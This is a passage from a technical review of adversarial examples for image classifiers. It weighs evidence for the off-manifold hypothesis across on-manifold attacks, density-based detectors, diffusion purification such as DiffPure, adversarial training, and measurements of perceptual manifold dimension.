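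Halving the error takes 16 times as many images for the six-dimensional surfaces of FONTS, and about two million times as many for a 40-dimensional surface. Learned generators may do better than this worst case, but they are unlikely to locate the manifold of photographs to within the length of a typical perturbation. An attack that stays on a learned manifold can therefore still leave the real one. Stutz and colleagues saw this on faces, where most of their on-manifold examples looked unrealistic.

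Koulakis and Seibold propose simple image sets with known geometry as an alternative, including shapes that vary only in size, angle and position. They can calculate the reach of each set's manifold, which is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. Projecting an attacked image back to the manifold, as Stutz and colleagues did, is guaranteed to give a unique result only if the perturbation is shorter than the reach.

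Some attacks also change what the picture shows. When Shamir and colleagues confined an attack to their approximate manifold, it made a plane look more like a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings. If the attack goes far enough, "bird" becomes the right answer. When Stutz and colleagues used one generative model for all classes, some of their on-manifold examples crossed into another class. Training on these examples with the original labels made the network slightly less accurate on new images than ordinary training did. Using a generator for a single class, as Xiao and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model of handwritten 7s can produce something that looks like a 1.

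The classifiers also differed in accuracy before any attack. The Squiggles network was wrong on 1.25% of new images, while the networks for rendered scenes and StyleGAN images were wrong on about 25%. By the reasoning of Stutz and colleagues, on-manifold attacks should succeed far more often against the less accurate networks, and they did. The manifold in the StyleGAN experiment was exact, so a poor approximation cannot explain why on-manifold accuracy fell to 0.26%. The remaining possible explanations are the network's high error rate, the size of the changes and possible changes of label.

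Squiggles is the only one of these experiments with an exact manifold, recomputed labels and a highly accurate classifier, and its results strongly support the off-manifold view. It is also the experiment least like classifying photographs. Photographs may have many more than 200 dimensions, and no training set of photographs covers its task as densely as the 66 million curves cover the Squiggles task.

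### Searches through diffusion models

Some recent attacks use diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images than the generators in most of these studies. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code that a diffusion model's decoder turns into an image. Its perturbations are smooth and spread over large areas, unlike the noise-like patterns of ordinary attacks, and they transfer well to other networks. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an attack confined to an approximate manifold in the latent space of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which also transferred substantially better than earlier attacks without a pixel budget. These results agree with the claim of Liu and colleagues that the off-manifold part of a perturbation is specific to one network.

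However, staying within the outputs of a decoder is a weaker condition than staying on the manifold. The decoder only converts codes into pixels, while the diffusion process determines which codes are probable. An attack that changes a code without checking that the new code is probable can produce a picture that the full model would almost never generate.

*NatADiff* (2025) generates pictures by steering the diffusion process towards the region where two classes meet. For 12 pairs of classes, the study mapped the internal values that a standard ImageNet network assigns to these pictures. The pictures formed separate clusters between those of the true class and those of the target class. They could be clear pictures of the true class that the network misclassifies, or they could really combine features of both classes. The internal values can't distinguish these cases because they come from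 the classifier under attack, so people would have to label the pictures.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, generate a picture from random noise, then adjust an auxiliary network attached to the diffusion model until the classifier gives a wrong answer, while aiming to keep the true label unchanged. People rated the pictures as up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier methods, which often contained visible distortions. The method also found 20% to 100% more relevant failures in a similar running time. These failures are good evidence that classifiers make mistakes on realistic pictures. But because the method has no pixel budget and does not start from an existing photograph, they do not show how close those pictures are to a photograph that the classifier gets right.

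## Whether image models can detect perturbed images or restore them

If attacks work by taking a picture off the manifold, a good model of natural images should assign a low probability to the perturbed picture, and moving the picture back towards natural images should restore the right label. Researchers have built defences on both predictions since 2017. But a defence can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the manifold, so we have to look at how each one works as well as how well it scores.

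### Detecting perturbed images by their density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the manifold and tried to measure how far. They worked with φ(x), the list of values in the classifier's last hidden layer, because they expected the classes to form simpler shapes there than in pixel space. For a picture x that the classifier has assigned to some class, their kernel density estimate is proportional to

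Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ),

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of that class and σ is a width chosen in advance. A training image at a distance σ adds 0.37 to the total, and one at 3σ adds only 0.0001. The total is therefore low when few training images of the assigned class are close by.

This measure misses perturbed pictures that are close to the training images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore also ran the network 50 times on the same picture, switching off a different random set of neurons each time, and measured how much the output varied. A simple classifier then combined the two measures.

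They report how often the combined detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random non-adversarial one. Guessing would score 50%, and the detector scored 92.6% on MNIST and between 85% and 93% across their tasks. It would work less well in practice than these scores suggest. If the suspicion ratings of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector that scores 92.6% and rejects 1% of non-adversarial images catches only about 39% of adversarial ones.

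The "other" images in this test included noisy copies as well as clean ones. Random noise takes an image off the manifold about as surely as an attack does, so a detector that measured departure from the manifold should flag both. This detector learned to accept noisy images, so it must have responded to the perturbation's effect on the classifier, which noise of the same size mostly lacks. In a smaller MNIST experiment, the density under the correct class fell during an attack while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the label changed. But the classifier computes its label from the same hidden layer used for the densities, so we would expect such a crossing whether or not the image is on the manifold.

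In 2018 Ma and colleagues proposed a detector based on local intrinsic dimension. It applies a nearest-neighbour formula, like the one Pope and colleagues later used on whole image collections, to the network's internal values around a single picture. If the data lie along a line and a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives a dimension of 1.3. If the point is moved 10 units off the line, the distances become 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, and the estimate rises to about 32, because the formula gives a high dimension when the distances are nearly equal. Ma and colleagues reported that this measure beat earlier detectors by wide margins for five kinds of attack on three image collections.

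The same example shows why the method has to use the network's internal values. If we lift the point by only 0.1, the estimate stays at 1.3. An imperceptible perturbation would likewise hardly affect an estimate made in pixel space, because it is much shorter than the distance from one photograph to the next. Inside the network, the attack makes the displacement large. This detector, like that of Feinman and colleagues, therefore mainly measures the perturbation's effect on the classifier.

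PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests the pixels themselves. It uses a generative model that writes the probability of a picture as a product,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

so that each pixel value gets a probability given all the values before it. The test ranks a new picture's probability among those of the training images. An unaltered picture should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Song and colleagues found that adversarial pictures landed mostly near the bottom, whatever the attack and whichever classifier it was meant for. This is much better evidence for the first prediction, because the model had never seen the classifier. It also fits the earlier calculation that a change of 8/255 in every pixel value stands out clearly from camera noise.

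### What the failure of detectors shows

Most detectors of these kinds failed once attackers took them into account. Kindermans and Staats write that defences built on the off-manifold hypothesis "have a poor record of success".

The geometry makes this unsurprising. Near a given photograph, the classifier's score changes fastest in one direction and the detector's score in another. Keeping the detector's score fixed rules out only one of the thousands of directions in which the image can change, so a perturbation can still change the classifier's score unless the classifier's and detector's directions coincide. If they are 60 degrees apart, this perturbation has to be only 1.15 times as long as one that ignores the detector to have the same effect on the classifier, and at 25 degrees only 2.4 times as long.

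A picture can pass a detector that works inside the classifier and still be off the manifold. At least for small changes, a hidden layer with 512 values can respond to no more than 512 of the 3,072 independent directions around a CIFAR-10 picture, so a picture can move a long way in the remaining directions without affecting the detector. Ilyas and colleagues adjusted one picture until an ordinary network gave it the internal values of a different one. A density estimate in that layer would score the result as a typical member of the second picture's class, while a person sees the first picture with faint noise.

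A density model of the pixels does not have this blind spot, but it assigns higher density to smooth pictures than to textured ones, and it may be wrong in the very directions an attacker would pick. A perturbed picture may therefore go undetected because it is on the manifold or because the detector locates the manifold poorly, and the experiments on photographs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

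The failures show only that low density under a particular model does not cause the classifier's errors, since attackers can usually produce errors without it. Ordinary attacks produce detectably low density because they are not designed to avoid it.

### Replacing a picture with a more natural one

An image model must do more to restore a picture than to reject it. A purifier f turns the picture x into f(x), which the classifier then labels instead of x.

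The defence MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder trained on unaltered images. Because the autoencoder has learned to reproduce only such images, its reconstruction of an image slightly off the manifold of natural images should lie closer to that manifold. MagNet also rejects images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) uses a generator g that makes images from a latent vector z. It searches for the z that minimises ‖g(z) − x‖², where x is the input image, and gives the classifier g(z), so the classifier's input always lies on the generator's manifold.

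Searching a generator for the image closest to the input, then classifying that image instead, is nearly the procedure in a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem guarantees that an attacker must then change the input by at least half the distance to the nearest misclassified image on the manifold. But the guarantee requires the exact nearest image, and a search through a deep generator may stop at a different one. It also applies only to images that the generator can produce, and real photographs are seldom among them.

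PixelDefend repairs an image by changing each pixel, within a small limit, to the value that is most probable under its density model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 95% on unaltered images and 9% in a test that takes the repair into account. The paper also compares several image models as purifiers for a classifier that decides whether a person in a portrait is wearing glasses, under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16/255.

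| Image model | How it finds the replacement | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | Encoding and decoding | 99.43% | 0.00% |
| GAN | Search for the best latent vector | 97.76% | 10.80% |
| GAN | Encoder, then search | 99.37% | 26.37% |
| GAN | Encoder only | 93.95% | 75.00% |
| Diffusion model | Adding and removing noise | 93.77% | 90.63% |

The three methods that did best on unaltered portraits did worst under attack, probably because a method that preserves every detail of a picture also preserves the attacker's changes. The two methods with high robust accuracy each lost about six points on unaltered portraits. These tests were also fairly weak, and diffusion models scored much lower in later ones.

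### Purification with a diffusion model

The last row is DiffPure, the method Nie and colleagues proposed. It first mixes the attacked picture x_a with random noise,

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* rises from 0 to 1. It then runs the diffusion model's learned denoising process from t* back to 0. Each of many small steps follows the score towards more probable images and adds a little fresh noise. The result goes to an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model has trained only on natural images, so DiffPure needs no examples of attacks and can protect a classifier that is already in use.

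For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness steps relative to the picture, while the attack changes each pixel by at most 8. Raising t* adds noise, which hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the denoiser has to fill in more of it. Going from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy in one test from 77.43% to 81.40%. Beyond some point robust accuracy falls too, because the denoiser starts to produce pictures of something else.

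Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily reduces the statistical difference between clean and attacked images, and they describe the perturbation as being "washed out". But the noise they chose is too weak to hide the perturbation in a single picture. A typical attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.08, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in any one direction. After the noise is added, the clean and attacked pictures are still more than six standard deviations apart along the perturbation. Reducing this gap to one standard deviation would require noise with a standard deviation larger than the whole range from black to white. If DiffPure removes the perturbation, it must do so mainly through the denoiser, by treating the perturbation as something that does not belong in a natural image.

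By a second theorem, the distance between the purified picture and the clean original is at most the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. This bound is lowest at t* = 0, when no purification takes place, so it never guarantees that purification brings the picture closer to the original.

### Stronger tests

Nie and colleagues originally measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and between 40.93% and 44.39% on ImageNet at 4/255, depending on the classifier. These accuracies were higher than those of adversarially trained networks of similar design at the time.

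Other groups soon found that these tests had been too easy. Denoising takes dozens of passes through a large network, so early evaluations only approximated how a change in the input affects the final result. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a better approximation, and DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%, while that of a similar purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival method, measured 45.83% for DiffPure in its own evaluation.

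Much of the remaining robustness comes from randomness. DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, so an attacker has to prepare the perturbation without knowing what the noise will be. Nie and colleagues had already found some evidence of this when they replaced the random denoising process with an equivalent one that adds no fresh noise. Robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly.

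Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, separated the two effects by using the same random draw for the attack and the test. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. Perturbations prepared for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, so one that works for the first draw usually fails for the second. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had used a similar test and concluded that these purifiers rely on randomness and cannot remove perturbations. According to Liu and Wei, that paper reported robust accuracy of 16.8%.

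A real attacker normally cannot know in advance what random noise DiffPure will add, so 23.7% understates how well DiffPure protects a classifier in practice. But an attack that fails because the noise came out differently is not evidence about the manifold, so 23.7% is the relevant figure for testing whether moving a picture back restores its label. It is well below the original claim but well above the 0% that the same kind of classifier scores without DiffPure.

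### Whether purified pictures are closer to the original

Liu and Wei also found that diffusion purification moves attacked pictures further from their clean originals. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to any single pixel value grew from 0.03 to 0.32, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. They got the same result with other attacks, other ways of running the diffusion model, pictures altered only by random noise, and ImageNet.

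It does not find the nearest natural image either. That image would be at most 2.16 (2 × 1.08) from the original, by the argument of Fawzi and colleagues.

An image can still return to the manifold at a different place, as a slightly shifted digit does. The classifier labelled about 86% of purified clean images correctly, even though purification had moved them too. Liu and Wei found that purification made attacked images, as a group, statistically more similar to clean ones, but this similarity did not reliably predict robustness across purifiers and noise levels.

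Liu and Wei predicted robustness from how much purification compresses the differences between perturbed versions of a picture. When they purified many slightly different versions with the same random noise, the cloud of versions moved as a whole, and its radius shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. When the noise varied, the radius grew to 3.28. With fixed noise, DiffPure reduces a typical perturbation to about 23% of its size, so an attack of 8/255 is smaller than 2/255 when it reaches the classifier. From this figure and the classifier's own sensitivity to small attacks, Liu and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26% to 28%, close to the 23.7% they measured. For a version without random noise, they predicted about 10% and measured 10.9%.

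They explain the compression with a simple model in which images follow a Gaussian distribution. Each step towards higher density multiplies a displacement by

1 − h/v,

where h is the step size and v is the variance of the images in that direction. Suppose h is 0.002. In a direction with a variance of 1, ten steps leave 98% of the displacement. In a direction with a variance of 0.01, they leave 11%. Changes away from the manifold shrink and changes along it survive, which is what the off-manifold view needs a purifier to do. For real diffusion models, though, Liu and Wei define the on-manifold directions as those in which the score changes slowly, and these are the directions that the model compresses least. The claim that purification preserves on-manifold changes is therefore true almost by definition. It tells us about photographs only if the model's directions match the ways in which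 photographs really vary.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a compatible result by mapping how purifiers respond to small changes at different places in a picture. Purification seldom recovers the clean original, and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent change that does less harm.

### Newer purifiers

Some recent purifiers change the picture gradually instead of adding noise once and removing it. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, denoise the current picture at a low and a high noise level at every step. The low-noise result u₁ keeps fine detail but may keep the perturbation too, while the high-noise result u₂ is smoother and may lose part of the content. They then move the picture towards

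u₂ + γ(u₁ − u₂),

where γ sets how much fine detail to put back. The trade-off that DiffPure faces in choosing t* appears again in the choice of γ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a γ of 0.5 gave 82.28% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.56% under attack. With a γ of 1.5 the figures were 93.09% and 87.04%. At 3 accuracy on unaltered images was still 91.46%, but robust accuracy had collapsed to 55.79%, presumably because the perturbation came back along with the detail.

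In the main comparison, this method raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.27%. Accuracy fell to 71.09% in a stricter test that followed the complete purification process, while a variant that adds a learned model of perturbations scored 87.50% in that test. Wesego and Rooshenas ran the stricter test on only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about six to eight points either way. Both tests averaged over the purifier's random draws, so neither test's results are comparable with the 23.7% that Liu and Wei measured for DiffPure. DiffPure lost more than a third of its robust accuracy when another group retested it.

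The variant's high score is also weaker evidence about the manifold than it seems. Its perturbation model learns from adversarial examples, so the defence relies on information about attacks as well as about natural images.

Wesego and Rooshenas also tried smooth, large-scale changes chosen to be hard for people to notice, without the usual limit on pixel changes. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 0%, while the variant with the perturbation model kept 90.10%. They attribute DiffPure's failure to such changes being closer to the statistics of natural images, so a denoiser is less likely to remove them. The off-manifold view predicts this kind of failure, but anyone who holds it must also accept that the classifier was fooled by changes that a good image model treated as fairly natural.

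### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training, which uses no image model when it labels a picture, has held up much better under retesting. On ImageNet at 4/255, the most robust model in Bunzel's July 2026 review of the RobustBench leaderboard scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, the highest score under the leaderboard's standard attacks is still 75.28%, although *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network that scores 73.71% under those attacks as first in the overall ranking.

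Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, came close to the top CIFAR-10 score with a smaller network and much less training. They combined adversarial training with random noise and a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges sharp by averaging neighbouring pixels of similar brightness. Their best model scored 74.32%, or 73.00% when the test accounted for the randomness.

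The table compares these results with those for purification. A dash means that the source gives no comparable figure.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, highest leaderboard score | 93.6% | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Adversarial training with noise and filter (Stalder and colleagues) | 90.12% | 73.00% | – |
| DiffPure, original test (Nie and colleagues) | 89.02% | 70.64% | 40.93–44.39% |
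| DiffPure, stronger test (Lee and Kim) | – | 46.84% | – |
| DiffPure, random draw fixed (Liu and Wei) | 85.8% | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| Gradual purification, stricter test (Wesego and Rooshenas) | 90.62% | 71.09% | – |
| The same with a learned perturbation model | 91.01% | 87.50% | – |

Purification protects against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training does, an advantage the table leaves out. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, a network trained against L-infinity attacks at 8/255 scored 49.0% against those attacks, but only 19.2% against L2 attacks of length 1 and 4.8% against attacks that shift pixels slightly out of place. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three. Later tests suggest that DiffPure's figures are too high, but the pattern is what we would expect from a defence that relies on a model of images rather than on training against particular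 attacks.

Adversarial training's lead is consistent with the off-manifold view. If classifiers make errors because they lacked examples off the manifold, training on perturbed images supplies those examples and should fix the errors without moving any image back. Gains from cleaning up images do not always support the view. The filter that Stalder and colleagues used encodes nothing about natural images except that they tend to have smooth surfaces and sharp edges, yet together with noise it raised the robust accuracy of a medium-sized network from 61.60% to 69.60%.

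DiffPure seems to fail because its purification is incomplete, rather than because there is nothing off the manifold to remove. Shamir and colleagues could change the label of an average CIFAR-10 picture with a perturbation of length 0.30, but needed 1.87 when they stayed on their approximate manifold. An attack at 8/255 can't be longer than about 1.7, which is less than 1.87, so a purifier that removed the whole off-manifold part should save most pictures. DiffPure leaves about 23% of a typical perturbation, or 0.25 for one of average length (1.08), and an attacker can choose directions that shrink less. What remains is close to the 0.30 that was enough to change an average picture's label. These numbers are only a guide, because Shamir and colleagues worked with two classes and a rough manifold.

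An exact purifier exists only where the manifold is known exactly. Stutz and colleagues' search on FONTS came close, but it started from the correct letter and typeface, which a real purifier would have to infer.

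## How much of image space a classifier assigns to one class

Most of the evidence so far concerns where a perturbed photograph lies, but Salvatore and colleagues measure how much of the space of all possible images a classifier confidently assigns to one class. They think adversarial examples exist because a network's "cat" region extends so far through this space that every photograph, whatever it shows, lies close to it.

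### Perceptual manifolds and their dimension

The perceptual manifold of a class c is the set of all images that a network assigns to c with high confidence,

{ x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. Despite the name, it is not a thin surface. The output changes continuously with the pixels, so a network that is 95% confident about one image is still more than 90% confident about every image close enough to it, in all n directions. Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold that contains any images at all therefore has dimension n. A useful measure has to count only the directions in which those images vary appreciably.

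To sample a perceptual manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start from uniform noise, an image in which each pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. They climb towards higher ln p(c | x) by projected gradient ascent, with no perturbation budget, and stop as soon as the network's confidence passes 0.9. After repeating this up to a million times, they compute the variance λⱼ of the samples along each principal direction and combine the variances into the participation ratio,

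d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, d is 10²/66, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance. They also use an estimator based on each sample's two nearest neighbours, which gives only a lower bound.

| Network | Ambient dimension | Participation ratio, natural images of one class | Participation ratio, perceptual manifold |
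|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

For CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension are about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the region the standard network assigns to one class. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so its region consists of images that score at least 0.6 against a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The region for a string of random letters had the same dimension as those for meaningful phrases, and the samples for both looked like noise. But a typical photograph scores only about 0.3 against a simple description of it, so the region for "a photo of a bedroom" leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms.

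Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between these dimensions "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. But the comparison is uneven, because it includes any image the network would assign to the class but only natural photographs on the human side. People also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. Adding noise with the same total variance as the photographs raises the participation ratio of a class from 10 to about 40, and many of the pictures would still be recognisable. Nobody has measured the full set of images that people would confidently call a cat.

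The participation ratio does not measure volume either. A set made up of 3,072 equal line segments, one along each axis, has a participation ratio of 3,072 but no volume.

### The comparison of 18 networks

If extensive regions cause fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above 10. A smaller comparison on ImageNet, with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.8, showed the same trend.

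In a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples was recognisable. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, climbing from noise produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. Samples from most other classes and networks still looked like noise.

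The fixed threshold may exaggerate the trend. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about CIFAR-10 test images, but robust ones are usually only 60% to 70% confident about the images they label correctly. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore higher than a robust network's confidence in a typical photograph, and the climb has to go further to reach it. The comparison would be fairer if the threshold were based on each network's usual confidence.

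### From dimension to distance

A simple model connects dimension with distance. Suppose that the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with its centre at a random point of the image cube, and that we pick another random point. In any one direction, the squared difference between two such points averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in n − d directions, so nothing reduces the difference there. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance is approximately

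(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. The squared distance between two random images is 512, so a 20-dimensional region is hardly closer to a random image than a single random point is. An attack at 8/255 could cover a squared distance of 2, because its squared length can be as much as 3.

The second term makes the result less striking. Salvatore and colleagues simulated ellipsoids with radii between 6 and 30, chosen to give roughly the estimated volume of the standard network's region. At full dimension, the squared distance was still about 50, which is a distance of about 7, or about four times the longest perturbation the budget allows. Closeness depends on size as well as dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the formula its squared distance from a random point is about 468.

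They also measured the distance from noise images to the points where the climbs ended. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. 600 is larger than the model's maximum for any ellipsoid, probably because the climb does not find the nearest point and tends to push pixel values to extremes.

### What the samples inherit from noise

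Uniform noise varies equally in all n directions, so a million noise images that nobody has altered would also have a very high participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied how the estimate depends on the number of samples N. When every pixel value is available, their rule becomes approximately

1/estimate = 1/N + 1/(true value).

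For a million samples of pure noise, this gives 3,063 on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as the 3,060 that Salvatore and colleagues found for the standard network. At ImageNet size it gives about 130,800, which matches their figure of "over 130,000" if they used about a million samples there too. Their other measurements agree, since the samples from standard networks have the flat power spectrum of white noise and variances that cluster around 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise.

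The dimension may therefore depend partly on how far the climb went. Suppose the climb adds a displacement that varies along only 10 directions, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The participation ratio of the samples is about 3,058 if the displacement has a mean squared length of 1, but about 122 if the mean squared length is 100, even though the number of directions is the same. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds the same bias in measurements inside transformer networks, where noise of equal strength in every direction moves the participation ratio towards the ambient dimension.

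The finding still shows a weakness if the samples keep the dimension of noise, because a short move from almost any noise image then reaches the "cat" region. But dimension, distance and robust accuracy would then all be related measures of how far an image must move to change the network's classification, so we would expect them to be correlated even if dimension had no causal role.

Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratios for CIFAR-10 levelled off as the number of samples approached a million, and that the ranking of the networks was the same at every sample size. The ranking is therefore not caused by too few samples, but the starting noise could still influence it. They also started climbs towards the "truck" region from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and strongly correlated with the distances from noise, so distance from noise is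 a reasonable stand-in for distance from photographs, at least for that class. They did not report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs, which would have tested the influence of the starting noise more directly.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had already measured dimension without starting from noise. They took a training image of another class, drew a flat slice of random orientation through it, and searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class. Two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least n, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. The dimension of the smallest slice that reliably reaches the target class's region therefore indicates that region's codimension. Slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every CIFAR-10 class, which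 puts the dimension of each region above 3,000. The high dimension of these regions is therefore not just a product of the starting noise. However, the search did not limit the size of the perturbation, so it gives little information about distance.

Fort and colleagues also give a participation ratio of 260 for natural images of one CIFAR-10 class, which would mean that the most robust networks have about the same participation ratio as natural images. This figure is hard to believe, because they found that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to about 121. The value of 10 is more plausible.

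The noise-like appearance of the samples depends on the search as well as the network. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, wrote an image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together to match a phrase according to CLIP. They also shifted the image at random and added noise during the search. Adjusting the pixels directly had produced noise, but this method produced recognisable volcanoes and city streets, with the 1/f² spectrum of natural images. The images that CLIP matches to a phrase therefore include recognisable pictures as well as noise, and a sample mainly shows the kind that the search reaches first.

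### Whether high dimension causes fragility

A classifier can have very high-dimensional class regions and no adversarial examples. Suppose that every natural image is a plain square of a single shade, either between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1. Suppose also that a classifier labels an image "light" if its average brightness is above 0.5, and is 90% confident once the average reaches 0.75. An attacker has to change the average by at least 0.4 to change the label. A climb from noise brightens all the pixels together, but they still vary independently, so the participation ratio stays close to n, while that of natural light squares is 1. This gap is as large as any in the table, even though the classifier is as robust as the task allows.

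The evidence from real networks is mixed as well. Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension, and training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it. Their findings don't contradict the 18-network result, because they did not compare adversarially trained networks, but they do mean that a lower dimension is not generally a sign of a better classifier.

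None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, and adversarial training changes a network in many ways at once. An experiment that shrinks the confident regions directly would give better evidence of cause. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proposed a suitable method. They first proved that, in nearly every direction, networks of common designs assign some class a probability of almost 1 far from the data. Far enough out, such a network is exactly linear along a straight path, so the gap between its two highest scores keeps growing. The theorem needs unlimited pixel values, so it does not apply directly to images, but it shows that nothing in the design lowers a network's confidence away from its training data. Their remedy is to train the network to give every class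 the same probability throughout a small neighbourhood around each of many noise images.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used unrelated photographs instead of the noise. They never trained their network on perturbed CIFAR-10 images, yet its robust accuracy against perturbations of L2 length 0.5 rose from 0% to 52.3%. This is the best evidence that reducing a classifier's confidence away from its data makes it more robust near that data. On a reduced version of ImageNet, however, the same method reached only 6.2%, while adversarial training reached 47.7%.

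Shrinking a network's confident regions everywhere does not seem necessary for robustness to small perturbations either. On images of house numbers, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 68.1%, while average confidence on unrelated images rose from 61.5% to 67.1%. Average confidence is only a rough guide to the size of a region, however.

### Human-like gradients

Another property of robust networks helps to explain the recognisable samples. The gradient of an ordinary network, displayed as a picture, looks like noise, while that of a robust network tends to outline the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to robustness off the manifold. They add slight random noise u to an image x, take the part u_off that points away from the manifold, and compare the effects on the network's output f:

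average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² ÷ average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]².

For very small noise, the output changes in proportion to the gradient, so this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If a network is insensitive to off-manifold changes, its gradient must therefore lie along the manifold. This is almost a restatement, but it makes a vague visual impression measurable. With a 128-dimensional manifold in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a gradient in a random direction would have a ratio of about 96%.

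Robust training treats on-manifold and off-manifold directions the same way, so it is not obvious why it should produce this property. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the effect on accuracy. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient should shrink the off-manifold part first, because shrinking that part does not reduce accuracy on real images, whereas shrinking the on-manifold part makes the classes harder to tell apart.

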